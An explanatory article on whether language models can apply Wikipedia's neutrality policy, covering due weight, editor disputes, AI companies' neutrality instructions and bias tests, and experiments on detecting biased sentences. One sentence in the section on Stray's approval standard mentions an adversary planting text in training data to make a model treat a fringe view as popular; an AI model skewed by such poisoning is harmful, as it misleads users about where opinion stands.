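# Can AI models learn to apply Wikipedia's neutrality policy?

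## What does Wikipedia's neutrality policy ask of a writer?

Wikipedia's neutral point of view (NPOV) policy requires an article to represent the significant published views on its subject fairly, in proportion to their standing, and without the writer's own bias. It dates from February 2001 and was the English Wikipedia's first policy, according to the Wikipedia editor Risker in *A global standard for Neutral Point of View* (2026). The volunteers who write the encyclopedia also wrote the policy and enforce it. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts the site, rarely steps in. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025), a guide for researchers written mostly by Foundation staff, reports that 126 language editions had a page for the policy by October 2025.

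A language model is a program that has learned to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. Can it apply this policy as experienced Wikipedia editors do? The answer matters beyond encyclopedias because developers now often steer models by giving them written rules and hoping the models will apply them correctly to particular cases.

Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Like an AI*, chose the policy as a test for models because it is clearly written but hard to apply. Volunteers have written public FAQs, tutorials and worked examples for it, yet over three years the editors of one article, on clean coal technology, produced 142 rewrites of its 39 facts. Wikipedia also keeps a public history of every article, often with the editor's reason for each edit, so researchers can compare a model's judgment with what an editor did. Much of the research uses a collection of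 these edits called the Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus. To build it, researchers searched 423,823 revisions made between 2004 and 2019 for those that editors had justified on grounds of neutrality, then extracted pairs of sentences, one from before the edit and one from after.

### The five working principles

The policy page divides neutrality into five principles. The baseball, sky and Holocaust sentences below are shortened from examples on the page, which gives only the faulty version of the Holocaust sentence. The other two pairs are invented.

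| Principle | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Do not state opinions as facts | John Doe is the best baseball player. | Al Kaline and Joe Torre have praised John Doe's skill. |
| Do not state seriously contested claims as facts | The reform cut unemployment. | The finance ministry credits the reform with the fall in unemployment; the central bank credits exports. |
| Do not state facts as opinions | Physicists believe the sky is blue. | The sky is blue. |
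| Prefer nonjudgmental language | Unfortunately, the council rejected the plan. | The council rejected the plan. |
| Indicate the relative prominence of opposing views | Simon Wiesenthal calls the Holocaust a program of extermination, but David Irving disputes this. | The Holocaust was a program of extermination. |

A sentence that names nobody as its authority, such as "The sky is blue", is in what editors call Wikipedia's voice, which means the encyclopedia presents it as fact. Opinions may not appear in that voice. The usual remedy is in-text attribution, which means naming whoever holds the opinion in the sentence itself. For example, a writer can replace "Doe is the best" with a statement that Kaline praised Doe, which is a fact readers can check whatever they think of Doe. An early version of Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy instructed writers to "assert facts, including facts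 about opinions", but not to assert the opinions themselves. Sometimes a writer can do better than attribution by replacing the praise with the facts behind it, such as that Doe had the highest batting average in the major leagues from 2003 through 2006. Editors call phrases such as "many people think" weasel words, and they do not work as attribution because readers cannot tell who the people are or how many there are.

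The policy bans stating facts as opinions because attributing a settled fact makes it look open to dispute. Johnson and colleagues give the example "Scientists believe that the Earth is round", which is true and attributed but still breaks the policy. A writer who always hedges or never hedges will therefore break the policy, and has to know which claims are in dispute before deciding whether to attribute a claim or state it as fact.

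The principle on nonjudgmental language covers editorializing, which is wording that conveys the writer's judgment of the subject. Some cases are obvious, such as "unfortunately", but most are subtler. "Jim claimed he paid for the sandwich" hints that Jim is lying, while "said" would not. *Mind Your POV* (2018), a study of how articles and editors move toward the neutrality norm, gives an example in which "overseen" replaces "dictated". There is no list of banned words, however. Editors may write "Boston Massacre", even though the name clearly expresses a judgment, because readers will know it from the sources. Johnson and colleagues make the same point about "dictator", which may be a slur in one article and an accurate report of the sources in another.

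### Due weight and false balance

Wikipedia's neutrality policy asks writers to give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, a rule called due weight. The opinions of the general public and of the editors themselves don't count. This differs from neutrality in ordinary speech, which suggests treating both sides alike. Besides giving a view too many words, a writer can give it too much weight through detail, placement near the top, the choice of pictures, or setting two statements side by side.

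In 2003, Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales offered a rule of thumb that still appears, paraphrased, on the policy page. If most people in a field hold a view, a writer should be able to support it easily from standard reference works. If a significant minority holds it, the writer should be able to name prominent supporters easily. A view held by very few people does not belong in Wikipedia, whether or not it is true, except perhaps in an article of its own. The right amount of space for a view therefore depends on the article. The article on the Earth does not mention modern flat-Earth belief, but an article about that belief may describe it at length, provided that the reader can always tell that hardly anyone holds it. When reputable sources are split and neither side is clearly ahead, the writer describes both.

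False balance is the error of presenting a minority view as if it had the same standing as the dominant one. The faulty sentence in the Holocaust example can be misleading even if every claim in it is true. Wiesenthal, a survivor who spent decades documenting Nazi crimes, did call the Holocaust extermination, and Irving, a writer known for denying the Holocaust, did dispute that. But the sentence presents this as a disagreement between two people, when practically every historian agrees with Wiesenthal and only a handful of deniers agree with Irving. Attributing an established fact to Wiesenthal also makes it look like his opinion.

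Writers must keep the aspects of a subject in proportion, as well as the views about it. A biography can give too much space to an isolated quotation or a week's bad press, even if the material is true, sourced and impartially worded.

Johnson and colleagues divide the policy into two facets, tone and due weight, and consider due weight just as important and often much harder to assess. They add that most quantitative research has measured only tone. They also correct a common misreading by explaining that the policy calls for an impartial *summary* of reliable sources, so if those sources are overwhelmingly negative about someone, a compliant article will be negative too. A program that scores text for positive and negative feeling will therefore misjudge many neutral articles.

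Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other co-founder, who left the project in 2002, is a determined critic of due weight. His last draft of the policy, from January of that year, required articles to "fairly represent all sides of a dispute" without implying that any side was right. In *Revive the original neutrality policy*, he argues that the present text reverses this. People with different worldviews disagree about which sources are reliable and which views are significant, so he thinks editors who settle those questions beforehand have already decided which side wins. He has a point, because the policy relies heavily on the words "significant" and "reliable" but gives no procedure for applying them. His remedy is less convincing. He grants that an encyclopedia cannot cover every crank, so somebody must still decide whose views count. The dispute matters for testing a model because one that followed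 the 2002 draft would often get today's cases wrong.

The policy's wording has been stable for years. *Mind Your POV* quoted the defining sentence in 2018, and the version Johnson and colleagues quoted in October 2025 differs only by a single "of". The policy as Sanger quoted it in 2026 still bans taking sides and stating seriously contested assertions as facts. Practice has changed more than the wording, and Johnson and colleagues advise care in judging old edits by present standards, so a corpus that reaches back to 2004 should be used with some caution.

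The one substantial proposal of 2026 was a short baseline standard for other editions, meant for small and young Wikipedias whose editors lack the time to write a policy or translate the long English one. Editors opened a discussion of it on June 17, due to close on July 15. According to Risker, the English policy already contains everything in the proposal and would not have to change. The draft standard calls for impartial articles that reflect the range of knowledge in reliable published sources, but it has no explicit rule on proportion.

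### What a sentence can show and what only the sources can

Johnson and colleagues distinguish three scales at which to check whether text complies with the policy. At the scale of a sentence or paragraph, the wording should be suitable and a reliable source should support the claim. An article should give each claim the weight that the sources give it, and checking this requires extracting the claims and comparing them with the literature. For a whole topic, the check is which articles exist. If editors have written about the disgraces of one party to a conflict but not those of the other, the coverage can still be slanted even when every article is well balanced.

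The five principles do not divide quite so cleanly. Editorializing is usually visible on the face of the sentence: nobody needs a library to strike out "unfortunately". This is why Ashkinaze and colleagues confined their experiments to biased language, which a model can judge without outside information. An opinion stated as fact is also fairly easy to spot, since words like "best" and "greatest" give it away. Repairing it is another matter. In-text attribution requires a real person who holds the opinion and a source in which they expressed it, and if the sentence supplies neither, the writer has to go and look. (Inventing a plausible name would be a much worse offense than the original.)

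A writer needs outside knowledge even to recognize that a claim is contested. "The reform cut unemployment" has the same form as "The sky is blue", and its grammar and vocabulary don't show whether economists dispute it. Judging the relative prominence of views is harder still, because the writer needs to know the literature as a whole, including sources the article does not cite.

Some researchers build this limit into the task. In *Beyond Similarity* (2026), a paper on choosing which passages of a document to give a model, the model receives one sentence and several excerpts from the neutrality policy. It is told to apply only guidance it can carry out with information already in the sentence, and to add no facts, sources or viewpoints. If no such guidance exists, it must copy the sentence unchanged. This is a sensible guard against fabrication, but it also means a model could do the task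 perfectly without ever weighing one view against another.

### Why the policy leans on two others

Neutrality is one of three core content policies, which editors are supposed to read together. Verifiability means that a reader can check every claim against a reliable published source. An editor's certainty does not count. As quoted in a draft article for The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, the rule around the turn of 2026 required a citation directly accompanying quotations, contentious material about living or recently deceased people, and anything that another editor has challenged or is likely to challenge. The ban on original research excludes editors' own theories and analyses. Someone who can prove something that nobody yet believes has to publish the proof elsewhere and wait for reliable sources to take it up.

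Under these rules, a writer decides how much weight to give a theory by looking at how the reliable literature treats it, rather than by directly assessing the evidence for it. This may be easier or harder for a model than judging whether the theory is true, depending on whether it has access to the literature.

Editors also judge a source's reliability separately from its bias. A government's website is a biased source on the government's record but an excellent one for its official position. Editors can therefore use biased sources if they attribute the claims and give them proportionate weight. There is no master list of approved publications, but English Wikipedia has a page that summarizes past decisions about frequently discussed sources. These decisions have many conditions, several of which Johnson and colleagues list. Editors treat the technology site CNET as generally reliable only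 for articles from before October 2020, and HuffPost as reliable except on politics. They apply stricter standards to sources for any biomedical claim. A model could not learn any of this from the neutrality policy alone.

### How editors settle disputes

Most corrections need no debate. An editor changes the sentence and explains why in a one-line edit summary. If someone objects, editors debate the change on the talk page, the discussion page attached to every article. These records matter to anyone who studies the edits later. Johnson and colleagues describe how removing a passage about a controversy can look like whitewashing, even when the summary or talk page shows that the editor was moving it to its own article or taking it out until better sources turned up.

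An editor who thinks an article is slanted can also tag it, which adds a notice at the top that its neutrality is disputed, with a pointer to the talk page. According to Wikipedia's NPOV dispute page, an editor who does nothing on an article except add or remove the tag is probably abusing it. The page also attributes the vast majority of neutrality disputes to a confusion in which one person believes a claim is a fact and infers that stating it boldly must be neutral, while another denies that it is a fact, or that everyone would agree it is one.

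Harder cases go to noticeboards or to a "request for comment", which invites editors from across the site to weigh in. Editors are meant to reach consensus rather than vote. Sanger's *On genuine neutrality versus enforced consensus* quotes the current rules, under which an experienced editor, called the closer, reads the discussion and decides which position has the better arguments under policy. The number of editors on each side matters but isn't decisive, and people recruited to swing the result normally count for little or nothing. Practice may not always match these rules. One editor commented under Risker's article that consensus building "often ends up as a vote". Ashkinaze and colleagues cite a 2008 estimate that 40% of all edits went to coordination of this kind.

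Under the policy, editors also cannot override neutrality by consensus. But only the editors can decide what neutrality requires in a given article, and they do so by consensus. This circularity usually causes no trouble, but it did in November 2025, when Wales wrote on the talk page of the article "Gaza genocide" that it failed to meet Wikipedia's standards and, as Gizmodo reported, needed "immediate attention". He objected that the article stated in Wikipedia's voice that Israel was committing genocide, although the claim was highly contested. An editor replied that the wording came from dozens of hours of discussion and many requests for comment. Another asked why the findings of United Nations bodies and human rights scholars should carry the same weight as the "obviously partisan opinions of commentators and governments".

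Both camps were applying the policy. Wales relied on the principle about contested claims, and his opponents on the one about relative prominence. The policy does not rank the two principles or settle whether a government's denial makes a claim "seriously contested" when most of the specialist sources that editors accept reach the same conclusion. The community's answer was on the talk page, and a reader with only the policy could have argued for either side. Sanger takes the case as proof that editors now use consensus to decide which side is right, when they should use it only to decide how to describe the disagreement. According to the draft for The Signpost, other editors generally disregard his opinions because he has taken almost no part in the project since he left. Wikipedia banned him indefinitely on June 22, 2026 (Bandler, 2026, *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting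 ‘anti-bias initiative’*). Editors said he had canvassed for support outside the site, which he denies.

### Terms used in the experiments

A prompt is the text a person gives a model, consisting of instructions and any material they apply to. *Beyond Similarity* uses a typical prompt, with instructions, policy excerpts and a sentence to revise. A zero-shot prompt gives instructions without examples. A few-shot prompt adds a handful of examples with the right answers marked; Ashkinaze and colleagues used ten in their experiments. Neither kind of prompt changes the model itself. Fine-tuning is further training, on hundreds or thousands of examples, that adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output.

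Researchers give models two main tasks. Detection is deciding whether a text violates the policy, and neutralization is rewriting a violating text to comply.

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. Suppose a model reads 100 sentences, 50 of which violate the policy, and flags 60, of which 40 are real violations. It has also correctly passed 30 neutral sentences, so its accuracy is 70%. Coin-tossing would score about 50% on an evenly divided set like this one, which makes 50% the baseline for comparison. If only 5 of the 100 sentences were violations, a model that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate despite catching no violations.

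Precision is the share of the model's flags that were right, here 40 out of 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of real violations it caught, 40 out of 50, or 80%. The same measures work for rewriting. If an editor cut four words from a sentence, and a model cut those four and six more, the model's recall is 100% and its precision is 40%.

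## How does this policy differ from telling a model to be balanced?

The simplest way to ask a model for neutrality is a balance instruction, a short general request to be balanced, fair or neutral, with no rules for deciding cases. If a user asks for a balanced account of whether vaccines cause autism, one model might list arguments for and against in equal columns. Another might write that large studies have found no link, then explain where the belief came from. The request is too vague to determine which model complied. Wikipedia's rule of due weight excludes the equal columns because nearly all the medical literature is on one side.

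AI companies give their own models longer instructions than just to be balanced. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publish theirs. OpenAI's wording is close to Wikipedia's, while Anthropic relies mainly on treating all sides alike. But neither company's published test of neutrality checks whether an answer gives each view the space the sources justify.

### What the companies tell their models

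OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how its models should behave. In the October 27, 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025), the section on objectivity instructs the model to describe significant views fairly, especially those supported by reliable sources, and to "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support", which is nearly the same as Wikipedia's due weight rule. The section also warns against "false neutrality" where there is no valid opposing view, and instructs the model to answer questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" from the evidence. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to this section in the December 2025 and August 2026 revisions, although the August revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

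OpenAI, however, does not specify whose acceptance counts, whereas Wikipedia counts reliable sources and ignores the general public. A belief that half the country holds and almost no specialist shares would get very little space in a Wikipedia article on the subject, but a model following the Spec could defensibly give it anything from a sentence to half the answer. The phrase "evidential support" also encourages the model to judge the evidence for itself, which Wikipedia's ban on original research forbids editors to do.

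OpenAI's sample answers in the section lean further toward symmetry than the rule does. Asked whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, the model gives a paragraph in favor, a paragraph against and a sentence on the trade-offs. It attributes the arguments to "some proponents" and "opponents", which Wikipedia editors would reject as weasel words. None of the samples covers a disputed question on which specialists lean heavily to one side, so a model that learned from them alone would learn to split its answers evenly.

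The two policies give opposite instructions on some moral questions. OpenAI wants its models to stay neutral on euthanasia but to state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. Wikipedia's policy page uses genocide as an example of something an article may not call evil in Wikipedia's voice, though the article may report that a named person called it the epitome of evil. Each rule suits its setting, because someone who asks a chatbot whether slavery should be legal is asking for a moral judgment, while the reader of an encyclopedia article on genocide has not asked for one.

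OpenAI's neutrality is also only a default, whereas Wikipedia's editors cannot waive their policy even by consensus. A company that builds a product on OpenAI's models may instruct them to answer as an opponent of affirmative action would, and a user may ask for a one-sided argument.

Anthropic trains Claude to treat political viewpoints "with equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor". *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) traces this principle to Claude's constitution, the company's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. Anthropic repeats the point in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation in its own app. The version of November 9, 2026, in *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), includes several hundred words on even-handedness. On politicians and parties, Claude must treat every side with the same willingness, effort and tone,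 and its answers may differ "only where the facts differ". It must also state "settled facts and broad consensus plainly" and add no verdict of its own on what is "genuinely contested".

This symmetry holds between requests, so a single answer can still be lopsided. If a user asks for a critique of a senator, the model should give a full critique, followed by a few sentences on the strongest arguments on the other side. It should handle a request for a critique of the senator's opponent the same way. If a user asks only who the senator is, it should describe the senator's background, positions and record, without any arguments from critics or supporters. A Wikipedia biography, by contrast, covers criticism in proportion to its prominence in the sources, whether or not the reader was looking for it.

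### How the companies measure neutrality

In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company describes a test of about 500 prompts. They cover 100 topics, with five questions on each, running from an emotionally charged liberal version through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. On immigration, for example, the neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded". OpenAI's model GPT-5 thinking then graded the answers for five faults:

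- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another
- refusing to answer without a valid reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean less bias. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models show about 30% less bias than earlier ones. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little or no bias. Charged questions produced a moderate amount, and the liberal ones had more effect than the conservative ones. OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of answers showed any sign of political bias. The company acknowledges that this is partly because users seldom ask politically slanted questions.

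Uneven coverage of sides is the fault closest to a breach of due weight. OpenAI counts it only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", so the grader must first decide which viewpoints are legitimate. The simplified grading instructions OpenAI published do not explain how to do this. OpenAI also wrote the standard and the model answers, and used one of the models under test as the grader, so the scores measure how closely the models match OpenAI's own idea of objectivity. Selecting sources is a large part of being neutral for a Wikipedia editor, but the test excluded web search because separate systems retrieve and select the sources.

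Anthropic's November 2025 test uses matched pairs of prompts. eWeek's news article *Anthropic* reports that the company ran 1,350 pairs on 150 political topics, with requests ranging from formal essays to humor, and used AI models as graders. The graders checked whether the model served both sides equally well, whether it acknowledged opposing perspectives and whether it refused. For even-handedness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, though differences of a point or two probably mean little.

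Anthropic gives the example that a response would score poorly if it defended one position at length and gave the opposing one a single sentence. Wikipedia's policy calls for roughly that kind of answer on whether smoking causes cancer. The test covers only political topics, where specialists are often divided and equal treatment is more reasonable to expect. But political parties also disagree about questions on which specialists agree, such as whether human activity is warming the climate. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model treats left and right alike, but very weak evidence that it could give views their due weight in an encyclopedia article.

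The US government has given companies another reason to publish such scores. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directed federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order has no rule on how much space a minority view should get. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicized its work on even-handedness that November, as the administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI".

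### Neutrality as equal approval

Company graders apply the company's own idea of fairness. An alternative is to ask the people on each side of a dispute whether an answer is fair. Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a standard of this kind in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025). Under this standard, which he calls maximum equal approval, the best answer to a controversial question is the one that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage approving on every side.

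To apply it, a researcher writes several candidate answers and asks people on each side whether each answer fairly represents their view, among others, rather than whether it is the answer they would have wanted. Suppose that 85% of one side and 20% of the other approve of answer A, 55% of each side approve of answer B, and 15% of each side approve of answer C. Answer B wins. Nobody could run a survey for every question, so Stray suggests training a model to predict the results, much as companies already train models to predict which answers people will prefer.

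The definition is slightly ambiguous. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously, which would mean maximizing the approval of the least satisfied side. On that reading, an answer D that 70% of one side and 60% of the other approve of would beat B, because its lower figure is 60% and B's is 55%. If the shares must be equal, B still wins, even though more people on each side approve of D. Maximizing the lower figure seems more sensible than requiring equal shares.

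Stray's standard allows a model to persuade people as long as each side considers the presentation fair. He arrives at it by rejecting two simpler ideas. A model trained never to change anyone's political opinions would have to hide good arguments, or even lie, whenever the facts might change a user's mind. Having the model just present the facts also fails, because a writer can mislead by choosing which true statements to include. Stray relies on the equal dignity of the people who hold competing views and doesn't claim that the views have equal merit.

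Stray presents the idea as a quantitative version of Wikipedia's neutrality policy and quotes a passage in which the aim is for all the major participants in a dispute to agree that the text presents their views "accurately and as completely as the context permits". This covers the part of the policy about describing views fairly but leaves out the part about proportion. Under due weight, a view's supporters may be very dissatisfied with the space it gets. If all flat-Earth believers found the Wikipedia article on their view unfair, that alone would not give editors a reason to change it. In Stray's version, a view qualifies if many people hold it, or perhaps if it affects many people, and every qualifying group then counts equally, whatever its size.

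He tried the idea on the question of whether the war in Gaza is a genocide, using three answers from a small Llama model. He thought the best default was probably the answer that gave both sides' arguments and no verdict, although only a survey could confirm it. The editors who defended Wikipedia's "Gaza genocide" article had instead weighed sources and reached a plain verdict.

Stray acknowledges several difficulties. People who feel strongly about an issue tend to see even careful, balanced reporting as biased against them, so the best available answer on a question like Gaza might win only 20% approval from each side. Someone has to decide which groups count, and it may be practical to consider only three to five. An adversary could also cause the model to treat a fringe view as popular, for instance by planting text in its training data.

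The standard also rewards a side for being hard to please. If one side rarely approves of anything, its approval rate sets the limit, so finding a better answer means finding one that side will approve of.

### The three approaches applied to evolution

Practically all biologists say that humans evolved from earlier species. Many other people believe, usually on religious grounds, that God created humans in their present form.

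A Wikipedia editor would state in Wikipedia's voice that humans evolved, without attributing the claim to biologists. The editor would give creationism little or no space in an article on human evolution, but a great deal in an article about creationism. Opinion polls would not affect these decisions.

The companies' instructions lead to the same answer. OpenAI treats this as a factual question, like whether the Earth is flat, and Anthropic treats it as a settled fact that Claude should state plainly. The difference appears when a user asks for the best case for creationism. Both companies want the model to write it, and Anthropic wants Claude to present it as the case defenders would make and end with the opposing perspectives or the empirical disputes. The model should put the same effort into the case for evolution when a user asks for it, but this equal treatment does not extend to what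 the model states as fact.

Maximum equal approval can give a different answer even to the original question. Creationists are numerous, so they seem to qualify as a side. Stray himself is torn over the flat Earth. He thinks constantly hedging the well-supported fact that the Earth is round would be tiresome, but he would include the best flat-Earth arguments for a user who believes them. Suppose 95% of people who accept evolution and 15% of creationists approve of the Wikipedia-style answer. The standard would instead select a longer answer that explains the evidence for evolution and then gives the creationist case in terms creationists recognize as their own, if 60% of each group approved of it.

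That answer need not mislead anyone, because it can still mention that nearly all biologists accept evolution. But suppose more creationists would approve of the answer without that sentence, and the other side would hardly notice it was missing. The standard would then favor deleting it, creating false balance. Stray replies that people who value accuracy won't approve of an answer that omits important evidence. This offers some protection, but how much depends on how many of the people surveyed know what is missing.

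Symmetry and proportion therefore agree when the sources are evenly split and diverge as the sources become more one-sided. A model is most likely to confuse the two on questions that mix values and facts. For example, whether public schools should teach creationism alongside evolution is partly a question of values, and the companies want a model to present several perspectives on such questions without taking a stance. A model that treats the whole question as political could present the biology as unsettled too.

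### Checkable rules and general instructions

A detailed policy lets a critic show that a particular sentence is wrong. For example, a critic of "Scientists believe that the Earth is round" can name the rule it breaks and cite sources to prove that nobody serious disputes the claim. If the model was only told to be balanced, the critic can only offer a different idea of balance. Separate rules also let researchers test a model on each one and see where it fails.

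Equal treatment is easier to check than proportion. A tester can swap the parties in a prompt and compare the two answers without reading any of the literature, but checking proportion requires knowing what the literature contains.

Companies have good reasons not to simply adopt Wikipedia's policy. Wikipedia's editors write one article for all readers and can argue about it for months. A chatbot has to reply at once to one person, who may want a debate speech, a joke or a single sentence, and when it isn't searching the web it has no sources to consult. Stray points out that a widely used system will face thousands or millions of controversial questions that its designers never foresaw. A company that made its own list of reliable sources would also gain great influence over what its users regard as settled, and half the country might see the list as partisan. Equal treatment is easier to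 defend to customers and governments of either party.

Still, OpenAI does not think general principles are enough. It argues in the Model Spec that a model could in theory work out from broad goals how to discuss politics, but that its behavior would be less predictable if it had to do so on the fly. OpenAI therefore writes specific defaults that users and developers can override.

Equal treatment also requires a model to judge whether a question is "genuinely contested", in Anthropic's phrase, or whether both viewpoints are "legitimate", in OpenAI's. Wikipedia's editors make the same kind of judgment when they call a view significant, but they do it on a public talk page, where anyone can challenge them with a better source. A chatbot makes this judgment while answering, and the user may never learn that it made one.

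## Can a model recognise a violation when it is given the policy?

Models released in 2023 and early 2024 were only slightly better than chance at recognising biased sentences. Ashkinaze and colleagues gave three of them Wikipedia sentences, half of which an editor had judged to be biased. The models classified 58% correctly, against about 50% by chance, and adding Wikipedia's neutrality principles to the prompt made no significant difference. The test was harder than it looks, because people also struggle with sentences like these and the answer key is imperfect. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable, so these results are a poor guide to their performance.

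### How well people do

Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky studied how Wikipedia's editors remove bias (*Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language*, 2013). They collected 7,464 articles whose neutrality someone had disputed, and searched their histories for small changes that the editor had explained with the term "POV" or "NPOV". They sorted a sample of 100 changes into two kinds.

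Of the 100, 57 were cases of framing bias, which is loaded or one-sided wording such as "McMansions" for large houses, or "liberated" where one side in a war would say "captured". The other 43 were cases of epistemological bias, which makes a claim seem more or less believable than it should. "The research revealed" presents a finding as true, while "Kuypers claimed" casts doubt on what Kuypers said. Whether such a verb is biased depends on the facts. "Revealed" is fine if reliable sources accept the finding, but biased if only its supporters do.

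Recasens and colleagues then took 230 sentences that an editor had corrected by changing a single word. They showed each sentence to ten untrained online workers and asked them to find that word. Individual workers were right 30% of the time, and the most popular answer was right for 37% of the sentences. Picking a word at random would succeed about 2% of the time. A simple statistical program scored 34%, and Wikipedia's list of words to watch scored 10%.

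Some of the wrong answers were reasonable. In "Some Christians eschew orthodox theology", both the workers and the program picked "eschew", which sounds disapproving. The editor had replaced "orthodox" with "mainstream trinitarian", presumably because "orthodox" can imply that Unitarians believe the wrong thing. A reader who doesn't know about that theological dispute is unlikely to notice the problem.

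### How researchers built the Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus

The Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus (WNC) is a much larger collection of the same kind, which Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, built from the 423,823 revisions mentioned earlier. They wanted the remaining changes to be genuine corrections of bias, so they dropped a revision if it:

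- changed more than one sentence, or more than half the words in a sentence
- changed fewer than four characters
- corrected spelling or grammar
- added a reference or a link
- consisted mostly of proper nouns
- altered only things like tables or punctuation

This left 181,496 pairs of sentences, with about four changed words on average. The editor changed or deleted just one word in 55,503 of them. The corpus also includes 385,639 neighboring sentences that the editor did not change.

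Pryzant and colleagues checked 500 pairs by hand. They found framing bias in 58% and epistemological bias in 25%. Another 12% contained what they called demographic bias, such as a sentence that assumes every programmer is a man. In the remaining 5.6%, the edit did not correct bias. One such edit, from elsewhere in the corpus, replaced one battle's name with another.

The filters also removed most evidence about some parts of the policy. Editors often have to cut, move or add whole sentences to correct false balance, and they often add a reference when they attribute an opinion properly. Pryzant and colleagues excluded both kinds of revision. A model's score on the WNC therefore mostly reflects how well it judges wording, and provides very little evidence of how well it judges due weight.

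Editors seem to learn this work with experience. People who had been editing for less than a month made 15% of the neutrality edits in the corpus, but 34% of edits in a general sample. Pryzant and colleagues repeated the word-finding test with a new group of online workers, who found the right word 54% of the time. A program trained on about 50,000 of the corpus's one-word corrections found it 76% of the time. Editors' choices are therefore regular enough for a program to learn a good deal from examples.

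### Three models and six prompts

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested whether a general-purpose model could do something similar from instructions, without such training. They released a first version of the study in 2024 and published it in May 2026. They used Mistral Medium and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and the January 2024 version of GPT-4. Each model had to label 300 sentences from the WNC, one at a time, as "neutral" or "biased" and explain why. Half were biased originals and half were editors' corrected versions.

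The researchers wrote three definitions of neutrality. The minimal one told the model only to act like an expert encyclopedia editor. The second listed the policy's five principles, and the third replaced them with four rules about wording, chosen to match the kinds of bias in the WNC. They used each definition both alone and with ten labelled sentences on the same topic, which made six prompts. Testing three models on each prompt gave 18 conditions and 5,400 attempted verdicts, of which 5,358 were usable.

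The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts in each condition.

| Definition | Examples | GPT-3.5 | Mistral Medium | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | None | 57 | 57 | 59 |
| Minimal | Ten | 56 | 61 | 61 |
| Five principles | None | 53 | 60 | 63 |
| Five principles | Ten | 55 | 57 | 59 |
| Rules on wording | None | 53 | 59 | 61 |
| Rules on wording | Ten | 57 | 58 | 60 |

GPT-4 did best overall, with 61%, and GPT-3.5 did worst, with 55%. The best single result was GPT-4's 63% with the five principles and no examples. But each figure has a margin of error of five or six percentage points, so the ranking of the prompts is unreliable.

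The differences between prompts were not statistically significant for any model. Averaged across the models, accuracy was 58% or 59% with each of the three definitions. A test on 300 sentences could miss a modest improvement, but Ashkinaze and colleagues also analyzed all the verdicts together. Their result is compatible with adding the five principles lowering accuracy by about four percentage points, raising it by about two, or anything in between. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, at least for these models and this kind of prompt.

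However, the prompts differed less than their labels suggest. The "policy" the models received was five short headings, such as "Avoid stating opinions as facts", without the explanations and examples that fill the policy page. The minimal prompt also named the policy, telling the models to count a statement as biased "even if it slightly violates the NPOV policy". Wikipedia is a standard part of models' training data, so all three had probably seen the policy already. The experiment shows that reminding the models of the principles did not help, but it did not test whether giving them the full page would.

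Ashkinaze and colleagues also tried to improve GPT-4's accuracy with more elaborate prompts. When they gave it twenty worked examples and had it reason step by step, it scored 64% with the rules on wording and 62% with the five principles. It scored 61% when it wrote and revised its own instructions, and 60% when it had to name the type of bias before giving a verdict. The paper's abstract reports the 64% figure, but this comes from only about 90 sentences and has a margin of error of about ten points, so it isn't evidence that the elaborate prompt worked better than the simple ones.

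### Where the models went wrong

GPT-3.5 and Mistral Medium erred in opposite directions. Without examples, GPT-3.5 labelled 83% of the sentences biased, although only half were. Mistral Medium too often labelled biased sentences neutral, and GPT-4 made both mistakes about equally often. All three received the same sentences and instructions, so the differences came from the models.

When given ten examples, GPT-3.5 labelled 59% of sentences "biased", down from 83%, but its accuracy rose only from about 54% to 56%. It seems to have learned from the examples how often to answer "biased", without getting much better at identifying which sentences were biased.

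Most sentences were either easy or hard for nearly every combination of model and prompt. The easy biased ones usually contained an obviously subjective word. One praised a character in a novel for a "brilliant demonstration" of an idea and called the characterization "excellent". The hard biased ones had no such word. One stated that a bill "protects Americans against discrimination based on their genetic information". The editor may have objected to "protects", which takes for granted that the bill works. Another described how far people could see across Illinois on a clear day, and it is difficult to guess what was wrong with it.

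The models' explanations fit this pattern. When an explanation cited a word such as "sadly", the verdict was more likely to be right. Looking for loaded words is a sensible start, but it fails when a sentence is reporting someone else's words. One neutral sentence reported that an advertisement had called Obama a hypocrite for not supporting armed guards in schools. GPT-4 mistook the advertisement's accusation for the sentence's own and marked the sentence as biased because it "uses loaded language by calling Obama a 'hypocrite'".

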